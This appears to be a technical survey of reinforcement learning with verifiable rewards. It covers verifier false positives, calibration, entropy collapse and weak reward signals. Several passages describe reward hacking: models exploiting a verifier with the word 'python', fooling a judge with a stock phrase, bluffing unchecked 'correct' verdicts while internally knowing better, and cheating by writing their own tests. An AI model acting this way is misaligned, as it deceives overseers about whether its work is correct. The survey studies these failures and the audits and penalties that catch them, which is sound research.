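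These false rewards made little difference to what the models learned. On 292 exercises outside the training set, the models that trained on the original tests were 0.20 points less accurate than those that trained on the extra tests (90% confidence interval from 0.42 points more accurate to 0.74 points less accurate). False positives did not become more common during training, and untrained models already made most of the same mistakes. Two other small models also showed no increase in false positives over 800 steps, although the experiment could have missed a modest rise in one of them. False rewards also had little room to do harm, because even the models that trained on the extra tests gained only 2 or 3 points on new MBPP exercises.

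Zhang's result and the collapse in the arithmetic experiments can both hold, because the models had very different opportunities to repeat a mistake. Writing "python" earned a reward on every sum, so every update could strengthen the same habit. In MBPP, each gap in the tests affects only one exercise. Returning the input unchanged may pass weak tests for absolute value, but it earns no reward on an exercise about counting vowels. The exercise with the most false positives had 55 truly wrong programs, all different. The wrong programs were also ordinary attempts at the task, so rewarding them may not have hurt the model's ability to write correct ones.

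Another experiment by Egashira and colleagues supports this explanation. They made the verifier accept any answer whose length fell within a certain range. This was hard for the models to exploit, and in most cases it only delayed learning.

Gupta and Joshi, in a wider review, also conclude that the harm depends mainly on whether a model can find an error and reproduce it. Some real verifiers have errors of this kind. In one study, a language-model judge accepted replies that only sounded like the start of an explanation, and after a model was trained against that judge, 94% of the model's outputs were just "Thought Process:". The small effect of the gaps in MBPP is therefore not a reason to trust a judge that can be fooled by a particular phrase.

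### Rewards for unchecked verdicts

Some reward functions produce false positives by design. Suppose a model must say whether a program is correct or buggy. It can prove that a program is buggy by giving an input that makes the program fail. Tests cannot prove that a program is correct, so the reward function may accept the verdict "correct" without proof. The model is then always rewarded for calling a buggy program correct.

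Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, ask when such a reward teaches a model to bluff. Let $b$ be the payment for the unchecked verdict, $r$ the payment for an input that reveals a bug, and $p$ the share of the model's attempts at such an input that succeed. On a buggy program, a bluff earns $b$ and an honest attempt earns $pr$ on average, so honest answers should survive if

$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1$$

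With $p = 0.7$ and $b = 1$, for example, $r$ must be more than 1.43. In a group of $n$ answers that includes $k$ bluffs, the expected advantage of a bluff is $\frac{n-k}{n}(b - pr)$. The fraction is positive in every mixed group, so all mixed groups push the model in the same direction. This condition applies to a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. Dividing by it would move the threshold.

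Most of their experiments used logic puzzles, in which a model must say whether a statement follows from given facts and rules. They deliberately rewarded the answer "it follows" when the model had not proved it, to imitate the unchecked verdict on programs. They measured honesty as how often the model said a statement did not follow when that was true. They also tested two code models, and a reward for saying "I don't know" in mathematics. Across seven conditions, no run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, which they defined as honesty of 20% or less. Puzzle models with no earlier reinforcement learning collapsed at a ratio of 0.80.

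When the ratio was just below 1, the outcome depended on whether better proofs earned more reward. Bottman and Oblomkov compared the normal reward, in which a checker confirms each proof, with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random. The lottery's chance of giving a reward equalled the model's initial success rate, so both methods gave the same average reward at the start, but better proofs did not increase the reward from the lottery. At a ratio of 0.95, honesty in all four models trained with the checker first fell to between 6% and 48%, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. Their success rate had risen from 0.77 to about 0.87, which raised the ratio to about 1.07. All four models trained with the lottery collapsed.

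The full condition is $\tilde{p}r/b > 1 + \kappa$, where $\tilde{p}$ is the current success rate on items to which the model still gives both verdicts. The extra term, $\kappa$, is the influence of the correct programs, since learning to call these correct also makes a model more likely to call buggy ones correct. This influence fades as the model settles on the right verdict for correct programs, so runs slightly above the threshold first move towards bluffing and then recover.

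Rewarding honest verdicts too heavily causes the opposite error. At a ratio of 3, the two code models recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct, down from 80% and 74% before training. At a ratio of 2, they did about as well as before training. Bottman and Oblomkov recommend keeping the ratio some margin above 1 but low enough to avoid this error. A developer who wants a lower ratio can start with a high one and reduce it once the model's success rate has risen.

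A model that has collapsed into bluffing can still distinguish true statements from false ones internally but no longer reports the difference, so this collapse is not simply forgetting. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to detect whether a statement follows from the rules. They then applied it to ten collapsed puzzle models. Given one statement that follows and one that does not, the probe still scored the true one higher 92% to 99% of the time. But the false statements' scores had risen, and at its original cutoff the probe labelled 55% to 98% of them as true.

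### Evidence about confidence

None of these three studies measured calibration. Egashira and colleagues measured accuracy, and Bottman and Oblomkov measured honesty. Zhang measured accuracy and also checked, in two models, whether training had raised the probability of false positives more than that of correct programs, but found no detectable difference after adjusting for length. Ma and colleagues tracked confidence during RLVR without planted errors and found that overconfidence still grew. If a wrong answer earns a reward every time, it should become more probable, and a confidence score based on token probabilities would then rise as accuracy fell. This prediction is reasonable, but the experiments above do not test it.

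### Audits and stronger verifiers

Finding out which accepted answers are wrong requires information about correctness from outside the training record. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* by comparing two cases with the same verifier, one where every accepted answer is right and one where some are wrong. The prompts, answers, rewards and weight updates are the same in both, so no monitoring system that sees only these can tell the cases apart.

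An audit checks some accepted answers more thoroughly to find errors the verifier missed. Moya and colleagues trained a small language model to replace the digits in a sequence according to a set of rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint in which only those two were correct. The model had already seen examples of copying the hint. After ordinary GRPO training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of its answers, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers then added a correction that makes the errors found by audits less likely without slowing the rise in the acceptance rate. The model's accuracy reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them.

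Thorough checks can be expensive, so it helps to audit the answers that influence training most. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, start from the advantage of an accepted answer in a group of $K$ answers, of which the verifier accepts $k$:

$$A = \sqrt{\frac{(K-1)(K-k)}{Kk}}$$

In a group of 16 answers, an accepted answer's normalized advantage is 3.75 if the verifier accepts only that answer and 0.97 if it accepts eight. A false positive does the most damage when few other answers pass, so Li and colleagues first audit the groups with the fewest accepted answers.

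If four of the 16 answers are caught cheating and the other 12 fail, giving all 16 the reward for failure teaches the model nothing, because no answer scores better than another. Li and colleagues instead set the reward for cheating as far below the reward for failure as the reward for success is above it. With 3.5 for success and 0.5 for failure, an answer caught cheating gets −2.5.

The experiment used programming problems where a model could cheat by supplying its own test function. At the start, about a quarter of the answers were cheats. Auditing a third of the accepted answers, in order of influence, cut cheating to near zero within about ten steps in all three runs. Auditing groups in random order, with the same penalty, took about twice as many audits, and 36% to 52% of answers were cheats late in training.

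Developers can also look for weak tests before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per exercise from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. These counts were a good predictor of which exercises would later produce false positives, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Repairing the tests for the 18 worst exercises would remove about half of the false positives. The method does not predict how much harm the false positives will do.

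Another option is to use an exact verifier for some training steps. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, when one was used at every tenth step, most runs that would otherwise have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing the "python" collapse required using it at every second step, and even then the models usually kept the rewarded habit and combined it with correct calculation.

Replacing the verifier with a more accurate one often helps less than expected from its accuracy. Gupta and Joshi cite a model-based checker that was far more accurate than a standard rule-based one but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. A small model that rechecked only the rejected answers added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. When certain phrases fool a judge, developers can add them to its training. In one study, this prevented all eight collapses that false positives had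 caused, but newly found phrases still fooled the improved judges 9% to 31% of the time.

### Noise correction

Noise correction adjusts the training update for the verifier's error rates. If a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, their average rewards are 0.9 and 0.2. Subtracting 0.2 from each reward and dividing by 0.7 restores the correct averages of 1 and 0. El Mansouri and colleagues estimate the error rates from labelled examples. They apply the correction after GRPO has normalised the rewards, because normalisation would cancel a correction made before it. With real reward models, this improved accuracy by up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in programming.

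The noise correction method assumes that the verifier is equally likely to accept any wrong answer to a given question. If the verifier instead accepts every wrong answer containing "python" and no others, those answers still get the same reward as a right one, because the method subtracts the same number from every answer's reward and divides every result by the same number. Gupta and Joshi found no study that had tested noise correction on errors a model can learn to trigger.

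## Overconfidence and loss of variety under correct rewards

Even with a perfect verifier, which never rewards wrong answers, training can raise a model's confidence faster than its accuracy, and a model that once solved problems in several ways can settle on one. Part of the cause is that the reward usually doesn't depend on the model's confidence. The rest is how the algorithm turns rewards into updates. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can favour extreme probabilities, and reinforcement tends to strengthen choices that were already likely.

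### Rewards that ignore confidence

A right-or-wrong reward ignores the model's stated confidence. A wrong answer gets 0 whether the model says it is 99% or 20% sure, and a correct answer gets 1 at any stated confidence, even if it was a lucky guess.

GRPO partly corrects token probabilities, because it makes a wrong answer less likely when other answers in its group are right. But a model that is nearly certain of a wrong answer will give it almost every time, and if all eight answers in a group are wrong, every advantage is zero and training doesn't correct the error. When the model gets a question right six times out of eight, however, training keeps raising the probability of the right answer.

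Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, with GRPO on mathematics problems for about 120 steps. Its average confidence, computed from token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so the model was almost equally confident in all its answers. Their measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362 across five mathematics tests.

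Accuracy on the same tests rose from 49.0% to 60.4%, and the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.311 to 0.248. The published formula for the overconfidence measure adds up only some of the terms in the ECE, so the result could never be larger than the ECE. Presumably the researchers averaged over the overconfident groups alone. If so, calibration improved overall after training, but confidence exceeded accuracy by a wider margin in the overconfident groups.

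The confidence that a model states in words can become uninformative. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used a right-or-wrong reward to train Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two articles. The trained model answered 63.0% correctly, and its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37. A model with the same accuracy that stated 100% confidence in every answer would get the same scores. On six other tests, the ECE was 0.46, up from 0.40 before training.

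If a problem has two correct solutions, a model that alternates between them gets as much reward as one that always gives the first. Ma and colleagues therefore go too far when they state that the reward is highest only when a model puts all its probability on a single correct response. Since the reward is the same with or without variety among correct responses, whether that variety survives depends on the training updates.

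### Adding a calibration reward

One remedy is to reward calibration as well as correctness. In Damani and colleagues' method, RLCR, the model states a confidence $q$ after its answer, and the reward subtracts the Brier score:

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

Here $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the best report is $q = p$, because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule. The expected reward is then

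$$p - p(1-p) = p^2$$

which grows with $p$. The model therefore earns most by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true chance.

The logarithmic score is also proper, but it would not work here because a deliberately wrong answer could earn more than a real attempt. An answer with an even chance of being right, reported at 50% confidence, would earn $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$ on average, while a deliberately wrong answer reported at 0% would earn 0.

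RLCR cut the ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03, while accuracy fell from 63.0% to 62.1%. On the six other tests, it cut the ECE from 0.46 to 0.21 and raised accuracy by 2.3 percentage points. In mathematics, it cut the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. Damani and colleagues also showed the model 500 worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty before reinforcement learning. This gave the best calibration in mathematics, but accuracy on other kinds of question dropped significantly.

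Ma and colleagues' method, DCPO, keeps the two goals apart. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. The tokens before the marker receive an advantage based only on whether the answer is right. The confidence tokens receive a separate advantage, based on the distance between the stated figure and a target:

$$\text{target} = \lambda \times (\text{group accuracy}) + (1-\lambda) \times c$$

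Group accuracy is a steadier signal than a single right or wrong answer, but it is the same for every answer to a question. The second term lets the model learn to give its better answers higher confidence. DCPO reached 60.8% accuracy across the five mathematics tests, with an ECE of 0.128. When the researchers removed the separation, accuracy fell to 57.3% and the ECE rose to 0.258.

The theory behind DCPO assumes a proper scoring rule, but DCPO's confidence reward uses the absolute distance to the target, which is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5, and the model gets a question right 70% of the time but cannot tell which of its answers are right. The target is 0.85 for right answers and 0.35 for wrong ones, so the model earns the highest expected reward by always reporting 0.85. With squared distance, it would earn the most by reporting 0.70, its actual accuracy.

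### Does calibration cost accuracy?

Ma and colleagues argue that a reward like RLCR's must lose some accuracy, because improving accuracy and improving calibration change the weights in opposing directions. Their proof assumes an overconfident model that is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Making right answers more likely raises such a model's average confidence, but calibrating it requires lowering that average.

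The proof treats accuracy as fixed in the calibration gradient, so it leaves out the benefit of higher accuracy. Suppose training moves 10 percentage points of probability from a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.8 to a right one with a confidence of 0.9. Average confidence rises by 0.01 but accuracy rises by 0.10, so the gap shrinks by 0.09. The fall in ECE during Ma and colleagues' own GRPO run is consistent with this.

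Damani and colleagues' proof that calibration need not reduce accuracy is also limited because it describes the best possible outcome, which training may not reach. At a given stated confidence $q$, a right answer earns $2q$ more than a wrong one under RLCR, but always 1 more under the plain reward. If the model reports 10% confidence on a hard question, the difference under RLCR is only 0.2. Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation within a group restores the difference when every answer in the group states the same confidence, but not when the stated confidences vary.

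If so, accuracy should fall mainly on hard questions, and Ma and colleagues' results fit this. RLCR was 1.6 to 3.0 points more accurate than GRPO on the three easier tests, but 7.2 points less accurate on the 2024 edition of AIME, a difficult competition for American high-school students, and 4.2 points less accurate on the 2025 edition. Each edition has only 30 problems, so the AIME results are weak evidence.

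How much calibration lowers the score also depends on the baseline. GRPO scored 60.4% when the researchers computed confidence from token probabilities, but 57.4% when the model had to state its confidence in words. RLCR, which always has the model state its confidence, scored 56.5%, which is 3.9 points below the first baseline and 0.9 below the second.

Lee and Lee (2026) ran separate comparisons on three models in *RL-ARC*. The table shows their mathematics results alongside Damani and colleagues' results on HotpotQA and other tests, and Ma and colleagues' results on five mathematics tests. All the models output their confidence in words.

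| Model and tests | Accuracy, plain reward | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, plain reward | ECE, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA (Damani) | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, six other tests (Damani) | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics (Ma) | 57.4% | 56.5% | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics (Lee) | 56.9% | 54.8% | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics (Lee) | 66.6% | 66.0% | 0.32 | 0.16 |
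| Llama-8B, mathematics (Lee) | 59.5% | 52.1% | 0.35 | 0.29 |

The Qwen models lost at most about 2 points of accuracy on the kind of question they trained on. The Llama model, which had earlier learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs, lost more than 7, and its calibration improved the least. On unfamiliar kinds of question, Lee and Lee found RLCR 1.6 points less accurate than the plain reward in one model and 1.7 and 3.8 points more accurate in the other two. Their method also asks the model how confident it is in its reasoning, and penalises it when this confidence is high and the answer is wrong. It recovered most of the lost accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B and more than half in Llama.

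Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, report that accuracy and calibration can improve together. They blame the practice of writing confidence as text. Models trained with GRPO, RLCR or DCPO used so few different figures that right and wrong answers often shared the same one. Their method, CREDO, reserves two tokens, H and L, and reads confidence from the gap between their logits:

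$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_H - z_L)}}$$

This figure can take any value between 0 and 1, and training can adjust it directly by gradient descent instead of by trial and error. CREDO had the best accuracy and calibration of the methods compared, in both mathematics and programming. Some of the gain in accuracy comes from another change, which gives more weight to answers whose outcome was far from the predicted confidence, so the result doesn't show that calibration alone makes a model more accurate.

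These results suggest that the trade-off is not inevitable. The loss of accuracy was usually small and varied between models, and two methods avoided it.

### The standard-deviation bias

The algorithm can also cause miscalibration when the reward is properly designed for calibration. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) studied questions whose answers depend partly on chance, such as whether suppressing a gene will have a strong effect on a cell. The model reports a probability $\hat{p}$ that the outcome will be "yes". Its reward is the logarithmic score, $\log \hat{p}$ after a yes and $\log(1-\hat{p})$ after a no. This score is safe here because the model only reports a probability and cannot choose an answer that is sure to be wrong.

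Suppose the true chance is 70%, and a group contains two reports, 0.69 and 0.71. After a yes, the reward for 0.71 is 0.014 above the group's mean. After a no, it is 0.033 below. The average is

$$0.7 \times 0.014 - 0.3 \times 0.033 \approx 0$$

so the model has no incentive to move away from 0.70. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, which is 0.014 after a yes and 0.033 after a no. The advantage of 0.71 becomes +1 or −1, and its average is $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. GRPO therefore reinforces the higher report. It would do the same with reports of 0.80 and 0.82, although both are already too high.

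In general, let $r(\hat{p}, 1)$ and $r(\hat{p}, 0)$ be the rewards for a report after a yes and after a no, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ their averages over the model's reports, and $p$ the true chance of a yes. The true advantage of a report is

$$A = p\,[r(\hat{p},1) - \mu_1] + (1-p)\,[r(\hat{p},0) - \mu_0]$$

while for large groups GRPO's estimate is approximately

$$A_{\text{GRPO}} \approx \frac{p}{\sigma_1}[r(\hat{p},1) - \mu_1] + \frac{1-p}{\sigma_0}[r(\hat{p},0) - \mu_0]$$

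where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ are the typical standard deviations of the rewards after each outcome. When the reports cluster above 0.5, $\sigma_0$ is larger than $\sigma_1$, so the penalty for predicting yes too confidently counts for too little. The imbalance grows as the reports become more extreme. Without the division, the expected advantage is $(G-1)/G$ times the true one, where $G$ is the group size. This affects the speed of learning but not its direction.

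Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own random rate of yes answers. A minimal model chose a probability from 0.01 to 0.99 for each category. After training with GRPO, it chose 0.99 for categories with a true rate above one half and 0.01 for those below. Its ECE was 0.239, compared with 0.002 without the division. Accuracy was 75% in both cases, since exaggerating a probability doesn't change which outcome the model rates as more likely.

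Overfitting cannot explain the difference, because each category had about 500 questions and the version without the division learned nearly the right rates from the same data. Changing the limit on the size of each update had no effect.

The second experiment used real measurements from human cells in which biologists had suppressed one gene at a time. Qwen3-4B had to predict whether suppressing a given gene would strongly affect a certain pattern of gene activity. On genes outside the training set, GRPO had an ECE of 0.292 and an accuracy of 67%, compared with 0.036 and 68% without the division. PPO and RLOO, which also do not divide by the standard deviation, had ECEs of 0.038 and 0.040.

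The comparison somewhat exaggerates the practical gap. The researchers chose the best checkpoint for the three other methods and tested GRPO at the same late point, although GRPO's validation score had begun to fall much earlier. They also balanced the data so that half the cases showed a strong effect. Such effects are rare in reality, so even the calibrated models would need a prior-shift correction before use.

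Dropping the division did not reduce accuracy in either experiment. With right-or-wrong rewards, however, it changes how much weight different questions get. If one answer in ten is right, that answer's advantage falls from 3 to 0.9, and if five in ten are right, each right answer's advantage falls from 1 to 0.5. The single right answer then counts 1.8 times as much as one of the five, instead of three times as much. Zichen Liu and colleagues had already proposed this change in 2025 because the division weights questions by their difficulty.

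The bias towards extreme probabilities arises when every report in a group is scored against the same yes-or-no outcome. If a reward such as RLCR's grades each answer separately, the rewards for right and wrong answers in a group are divided by the same standard deviation, and the bias should largely disappear in big groups.

### How reinforcement drains entropy

Reinforcement also affects how varied a model's answers are. Suppose the model has two possible next tokens at some point in a solution, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the likely token leads to right answers and the unlikely one to wrong answers, training widens the gap between their logits, and entropy falls. If the unlikely token is the better one, the gap narrows and entropy rises.

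Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, capture both cases in one formula, building on an online article by Jiacai Liu:

$$\Delta H \approx -\,\text{Cov}_{v \sim \pi}\big(\log \pi(v),\; \Delta z(v)\big)$$

Here $\pi(v)$ is the probability of token $v$, and $\Delta z(v)$ is the change in its logit. When the logits of likely tokens rise relative to those of unlikely ones, the covariance is positive and entropy falls.

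In one version of the update, each logit changes by the learning rate times the token's advantage. If the likely token earns 1 and the other 0, the mean reward is 0.9 and the advantages are 0.1 and −0.9. With a learning rate of 0.1, the gap between the logits grows by 0.1, and the covariance is

$$0.9 \times 0.1 \times (\log 0.9 - \log 0.1) \times 0.1 = 0.020$$

The exact fall in entropy is 0.019. If the rewards were the other way round, entropy would rise by about 0.020.

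Entropy usually falls, because the tokens to which a pretrained model gives high probability are mostly the better ones. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance was high early in training, when confidence predicted correctness well, and then declined but stayed mostly positive. Good initial calibration therefore speeds up the loss of entropy.

They trained 11 base models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and programming, without a KL anchor or any reward for entropy. Entropy fell to nearly zero in every run. On average, 73% of the fall and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. They fitted accuracy $R$ to entropy $H$ with two constants:

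$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

If this relationship holds, accuracy cannot exceed $b - a$, its value when entropy is zero. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with a typical error of about one percentage point.

Researchers often call this loss "entropy collapse", although accuracy in these runs levelled off rather than fell. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the ceiling does not hold in general. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) added an entropy reward that switched on whenever entropy fell below its level before training. Entropy settled near that level, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and ended higher than with plain GRPO.

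The covariance formula has held up better. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) trained two Qwen2.5 models with six RLVR methods and measured how entropy changed between successive checkpoints. The formula predicted the direction of the entropy change in 42 of 44 cases and explained 94% of the variation in its size ($R^2 = 0.937$), with a median error of 12.7%.

The formula is a first-order approximation that follows from the definition of entropy, and in this test the researchers supplied it with the logit changes that had actually occurred. The close fit therefore shows only that the approximation works between checkpoints in real models, not what caused the logits to change. The runs also used only one random seed and one model family.

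Loss of entropy and overconfidence seem to go together. Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with a small entropy penalty, with no entropy adjustment, and with two sizes of entropy bonus. Plain GRPO raised the probabilities of both right and wrong answers and narrowed the gap between them. The penalty made this worse, while the bonuses reduced it, the larger one more so. This matters for deployed models that deliberately minimise their own entropy. However, the researchers compared only token probabilities and did not compute a calibration error.

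### Correct solutions that disappear

A model can become more accurate on its first attempt while the range of problems it can solve in many attempts stays the same or shrinks. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts.

Small groups of answers contribute to the problem. If a correct but unusual solution doesn't appear in a group, GRPO cannot reinforce it directly, and reinforcing the others takes probability away from it. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, worked out how often this happens. Let $\mu$ be the probability of any right answer, $\tau$ the probability of the unusual kind, and $N$ the group size. The chance that a group contains both right and wrong answers, and so changes the model, but misses the unusual kind is

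$$(1-\tau)^N - (\mu - \tau)^N - (1-\mu)^N$$

With $\mu = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.05$, this probability is 45% for groups of 2, 66% for groups of 8 and 19% for groups of 32. In groups of 2, the answers are often both right or both wrong, and then nothing changes. Large groups usually include the unusual solution. The risk is therefore highest for groups of intermediate size, which are common because large groups need more compute.

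Yu and colleagues looked for lost solutions directly by sorting correct answers by main strategy. They computed an effective number of strategies, which is 2 if a model uses two equally often and close to 1 if it nearly always uses the same one. After GRPO, the smaller model kept 94% of its initial number and the larger one kept 90%. All six methods reduced the number to some extent.

GTPO drove entropy almost to zero early in training and kept the fewest strategies. In the smaller model, it raised accuracy on a standard mathematics test from 48.6% to 61.0%, but pass@64 fell from 92.8% to 85.6%. Plain GRPO left pass@64 almost unchanged, at 93.0%. Methods that kept more strategies tended to have a higher pass@64, but this finding is tentative because it rests on only five or six methods per model.

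### When entropy rises instead

In some runs, true performance does collapse. YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics*, trained Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B with settings they chose because training failed under them. They counted a run as collapsed if its reward fell by more than half within 50 steps and stayed there for at least ten. Entropy rose sharply during the collapse in all the cases they show.

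They also intervened in training by filtering out some tokens' updates, using a calculation similar to the covariance formula to estimate whether each update would raise or lower entropy. Training stayed stable in all four combinations of model and data when they left out the updates that would raise entropy the most. When they also left out the updates that would lower it the most, training collapsed sooner than with no filter. On one mathematics dataset, Gemma collapsed after about 250 steps instead of 500. The earlier collapse rules out the explanation that the first filter helped only by making training gentler.

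The two kinds of failure need opposite treatment. Cui and colleagues' models became too predictable to find new solutions, whereas YSS and colleagues' models became less and less concentrated on good tokens. YSS and colleagues made four updates from each batch of answers, so the later updates used answers from a slightly outdated model, a known source of instability. But Cui and colleagues also reused answers, and their models' entropy fell. An engineer therefore has to watch both entropy and reward before deciding whether to raise or lower entropy.

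### Entropy controls

The oldest way to preserve variety is an entropy bonus, which adds a multiple of the entropy of the model's output distribution to the training objective. It is simple, but it spreads probability over bad tokens as well as good ones, and the right multiple is hard to set.

Another option is to change clipping, GRPO's limit on the size of updates. With the usual limit of 20%, a rewarded token with a probability of 1% can rise only to about 1.2% before its gradient disappears, while a token at 80% can rise to 96%. The upper limit therefore mainly restrains rare tokens, and raising it to 28% preserves entropy. The lower limit protects rare tokens by stopping penalised tokens from losing probability too fast. Jin and colleagues found that loosening it made entropy fall faster. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reaches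 the same conclusion about the two limits.

Cui and colleagues propose two remedies that act on the few tokens with a high covariance, which account for most of the loss of variety. Clip-Cov picks some of these tokens at random and ignores their gradients. KL-Cov penalises changes to the probabilities of the tokens with the highest covariance. According to the *Recipe* page in the documentation for verl, a training library, the better method raised average accuracy over GRPO by 2.0 points in a 7-billion-parameter model and by 6.4 points in a 32-billion-parameter one.

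Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, compared these controls with their own, OPEFO. It adds up the predicted entropy gains $I$ and losses $D$ in each batch, then multiplies the updates that raise entropy by $1+\lambda$ and those that lower it by $1-\lambda$, where

$$\lambda = \frac{D - I}{D + I}$$

If the losses total 3 and the gains total 1, $\lambda$ is 0.5 and both totals become 1.5. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with accuracy averaged over six mathematics tests.

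| Method | Accuracy | Pass@32 on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, eight updates per batch | 45.5% | 59.8% |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 50.1% | 61.3% |
| Entropy bonus | 47.8% | 50.1% |
| Higher upper limit | 49.8% | 57.7% |
| Clip-Cov | 50.7% | 59.0% |
| KL-Cov | 50.5% | 60.1% |
| OPEFO | 52.4% | 62.4% |

Two results suggest that entropy should not be a goal in itself. With the entropy bonus, entropy grew out of control after about 400 steps, and the model solved fewer AIME problems in 32 attempts than with plain GRPO, so the extra randomness had not produced more useful variety. Making one update per batch improved accuracy by 4.6 points, although entropy still fell to nearly zero. OPEFO also makes one update per batch, so balancing entropy accounts for only 2.3 points of its lead over GRPO. All the scores may be slightly too high, because the researchers used the same tests to choose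 each method's best checkpoint.

Clip-Cov, which limits updates on high-covariance tokens, can also fail. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, it gave the smaller model the best average accuracy, but the larger model collapsed. Between steps 3,600 and 4,000, the larger model's accuracy on MATH500, a standard mathematics test, fell from 60.8% to 0.2%, its answers grew until they hit the length limit, and it almost stopped giving final answers in the required format. Nearly all its answers were then wrong, so most groups of answers had no differences in reward to learn from, and Clip-Cov gave the model no way to recover.

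Other controls change which questions the model trains on or how much each one counts. Jin and colleagues found that training on about 600 problems gave roughly the same accuracy as training on 17,000, but that less varied data deepened the loss of entropy. Plyusov and colleagues reduce the weight of easy questions by multiplying each advantage by $(1 - s)^{\gamma}$, where $s$ is the share of correct answers in the group and $\gamma$ sets the strength. With $\gamma = 1$, a question that the model gets right seven times out of eight has an eighth of its usual influence. In Qwen2.5-7B, their method raised pass@256 in mathematics from 64.1% to 70.3% without lowering first-attempt accuracy or requiring larger groups.

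## Weak or missing reward signals

A reward can be accurate and still teach a model nothing. Suppose a model solves a problem 5% of the time and GRPO samples eight answers to it. The chance that all eight are wrong is $0.95^8$, or about 66%. GRPO learns nothing from such a group, because every advantage is zero. If $p$ is the chance of solving the problem and $G$ the group size, the chance that a group contains both right and wrong answers is

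$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

With eight answers, the chance of a mixed group is 34% for a problem the model solves either 5% or 95% of the time. *DRIFT* (2026) uses this calculation to choose problems for GRPO. At success rates between 20% and 80%, at least 83.2% of groups are mixed. Increasing the group size to 64 answers raises the share of mixed groups to 96% at a success rate of 5%, but each group takes eight times as long to generate.

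A training run can therefore stall without any visible fault. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, recommends recording the share of groups with identical rewards from the first step, because other measurements can look normal after learning has stopped. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) may describe such a case. GRPO learned nothing from a set of 30 prompts, each repeated about 80 times, but did learn from a set of 1,000. The paper's explanation is that, for most of the 30 prompts, all the answers soon earned the same reward, but it does not report how many groups had identical rewards.

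*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared two versions of GRPO across many checkpoints and found that relative performance was lower when there were more problems on which every sampled answer was wrong (a correlation of −0.86). This is consistent with GRPO getting no learning signal from those problems, but it does not establish the cause, since a weaker model also fails more problems.

### Vanishing gradients

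The problem is older than GRPO's popularity. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that the expected gradient for an input is close to zero whenever the model's possible outputs earn nearly the same reward. If $V(x)$ is the expected reward for input $x$, then

$$\lVert \nabla V(x) \rVert \leq 6\,L\,\gamma\,\sigma(x)^{2/3}$$

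where $L$ is the length of the output, $\gamma$ measures how strongly the logits depend on the weights, and $\sigma(x)$ is the standard deviation of the reward. The average reward does not appear in the bound. A model whose summaries all score 0.3 out of 1 has plenty of room to improve but no gradient to improve with.

Supervised training gives a strong gradient even when the model assigns the right answer a low probability. Suppose a single logit determines the probability $p$ of the right answer. The gradient of the expected reward is $p(1-p)$, which is about 0.001 when $p$ is 0.001. The cross-entropy gradient has size $1-p$, or 0.999, because the training data supply the answer.

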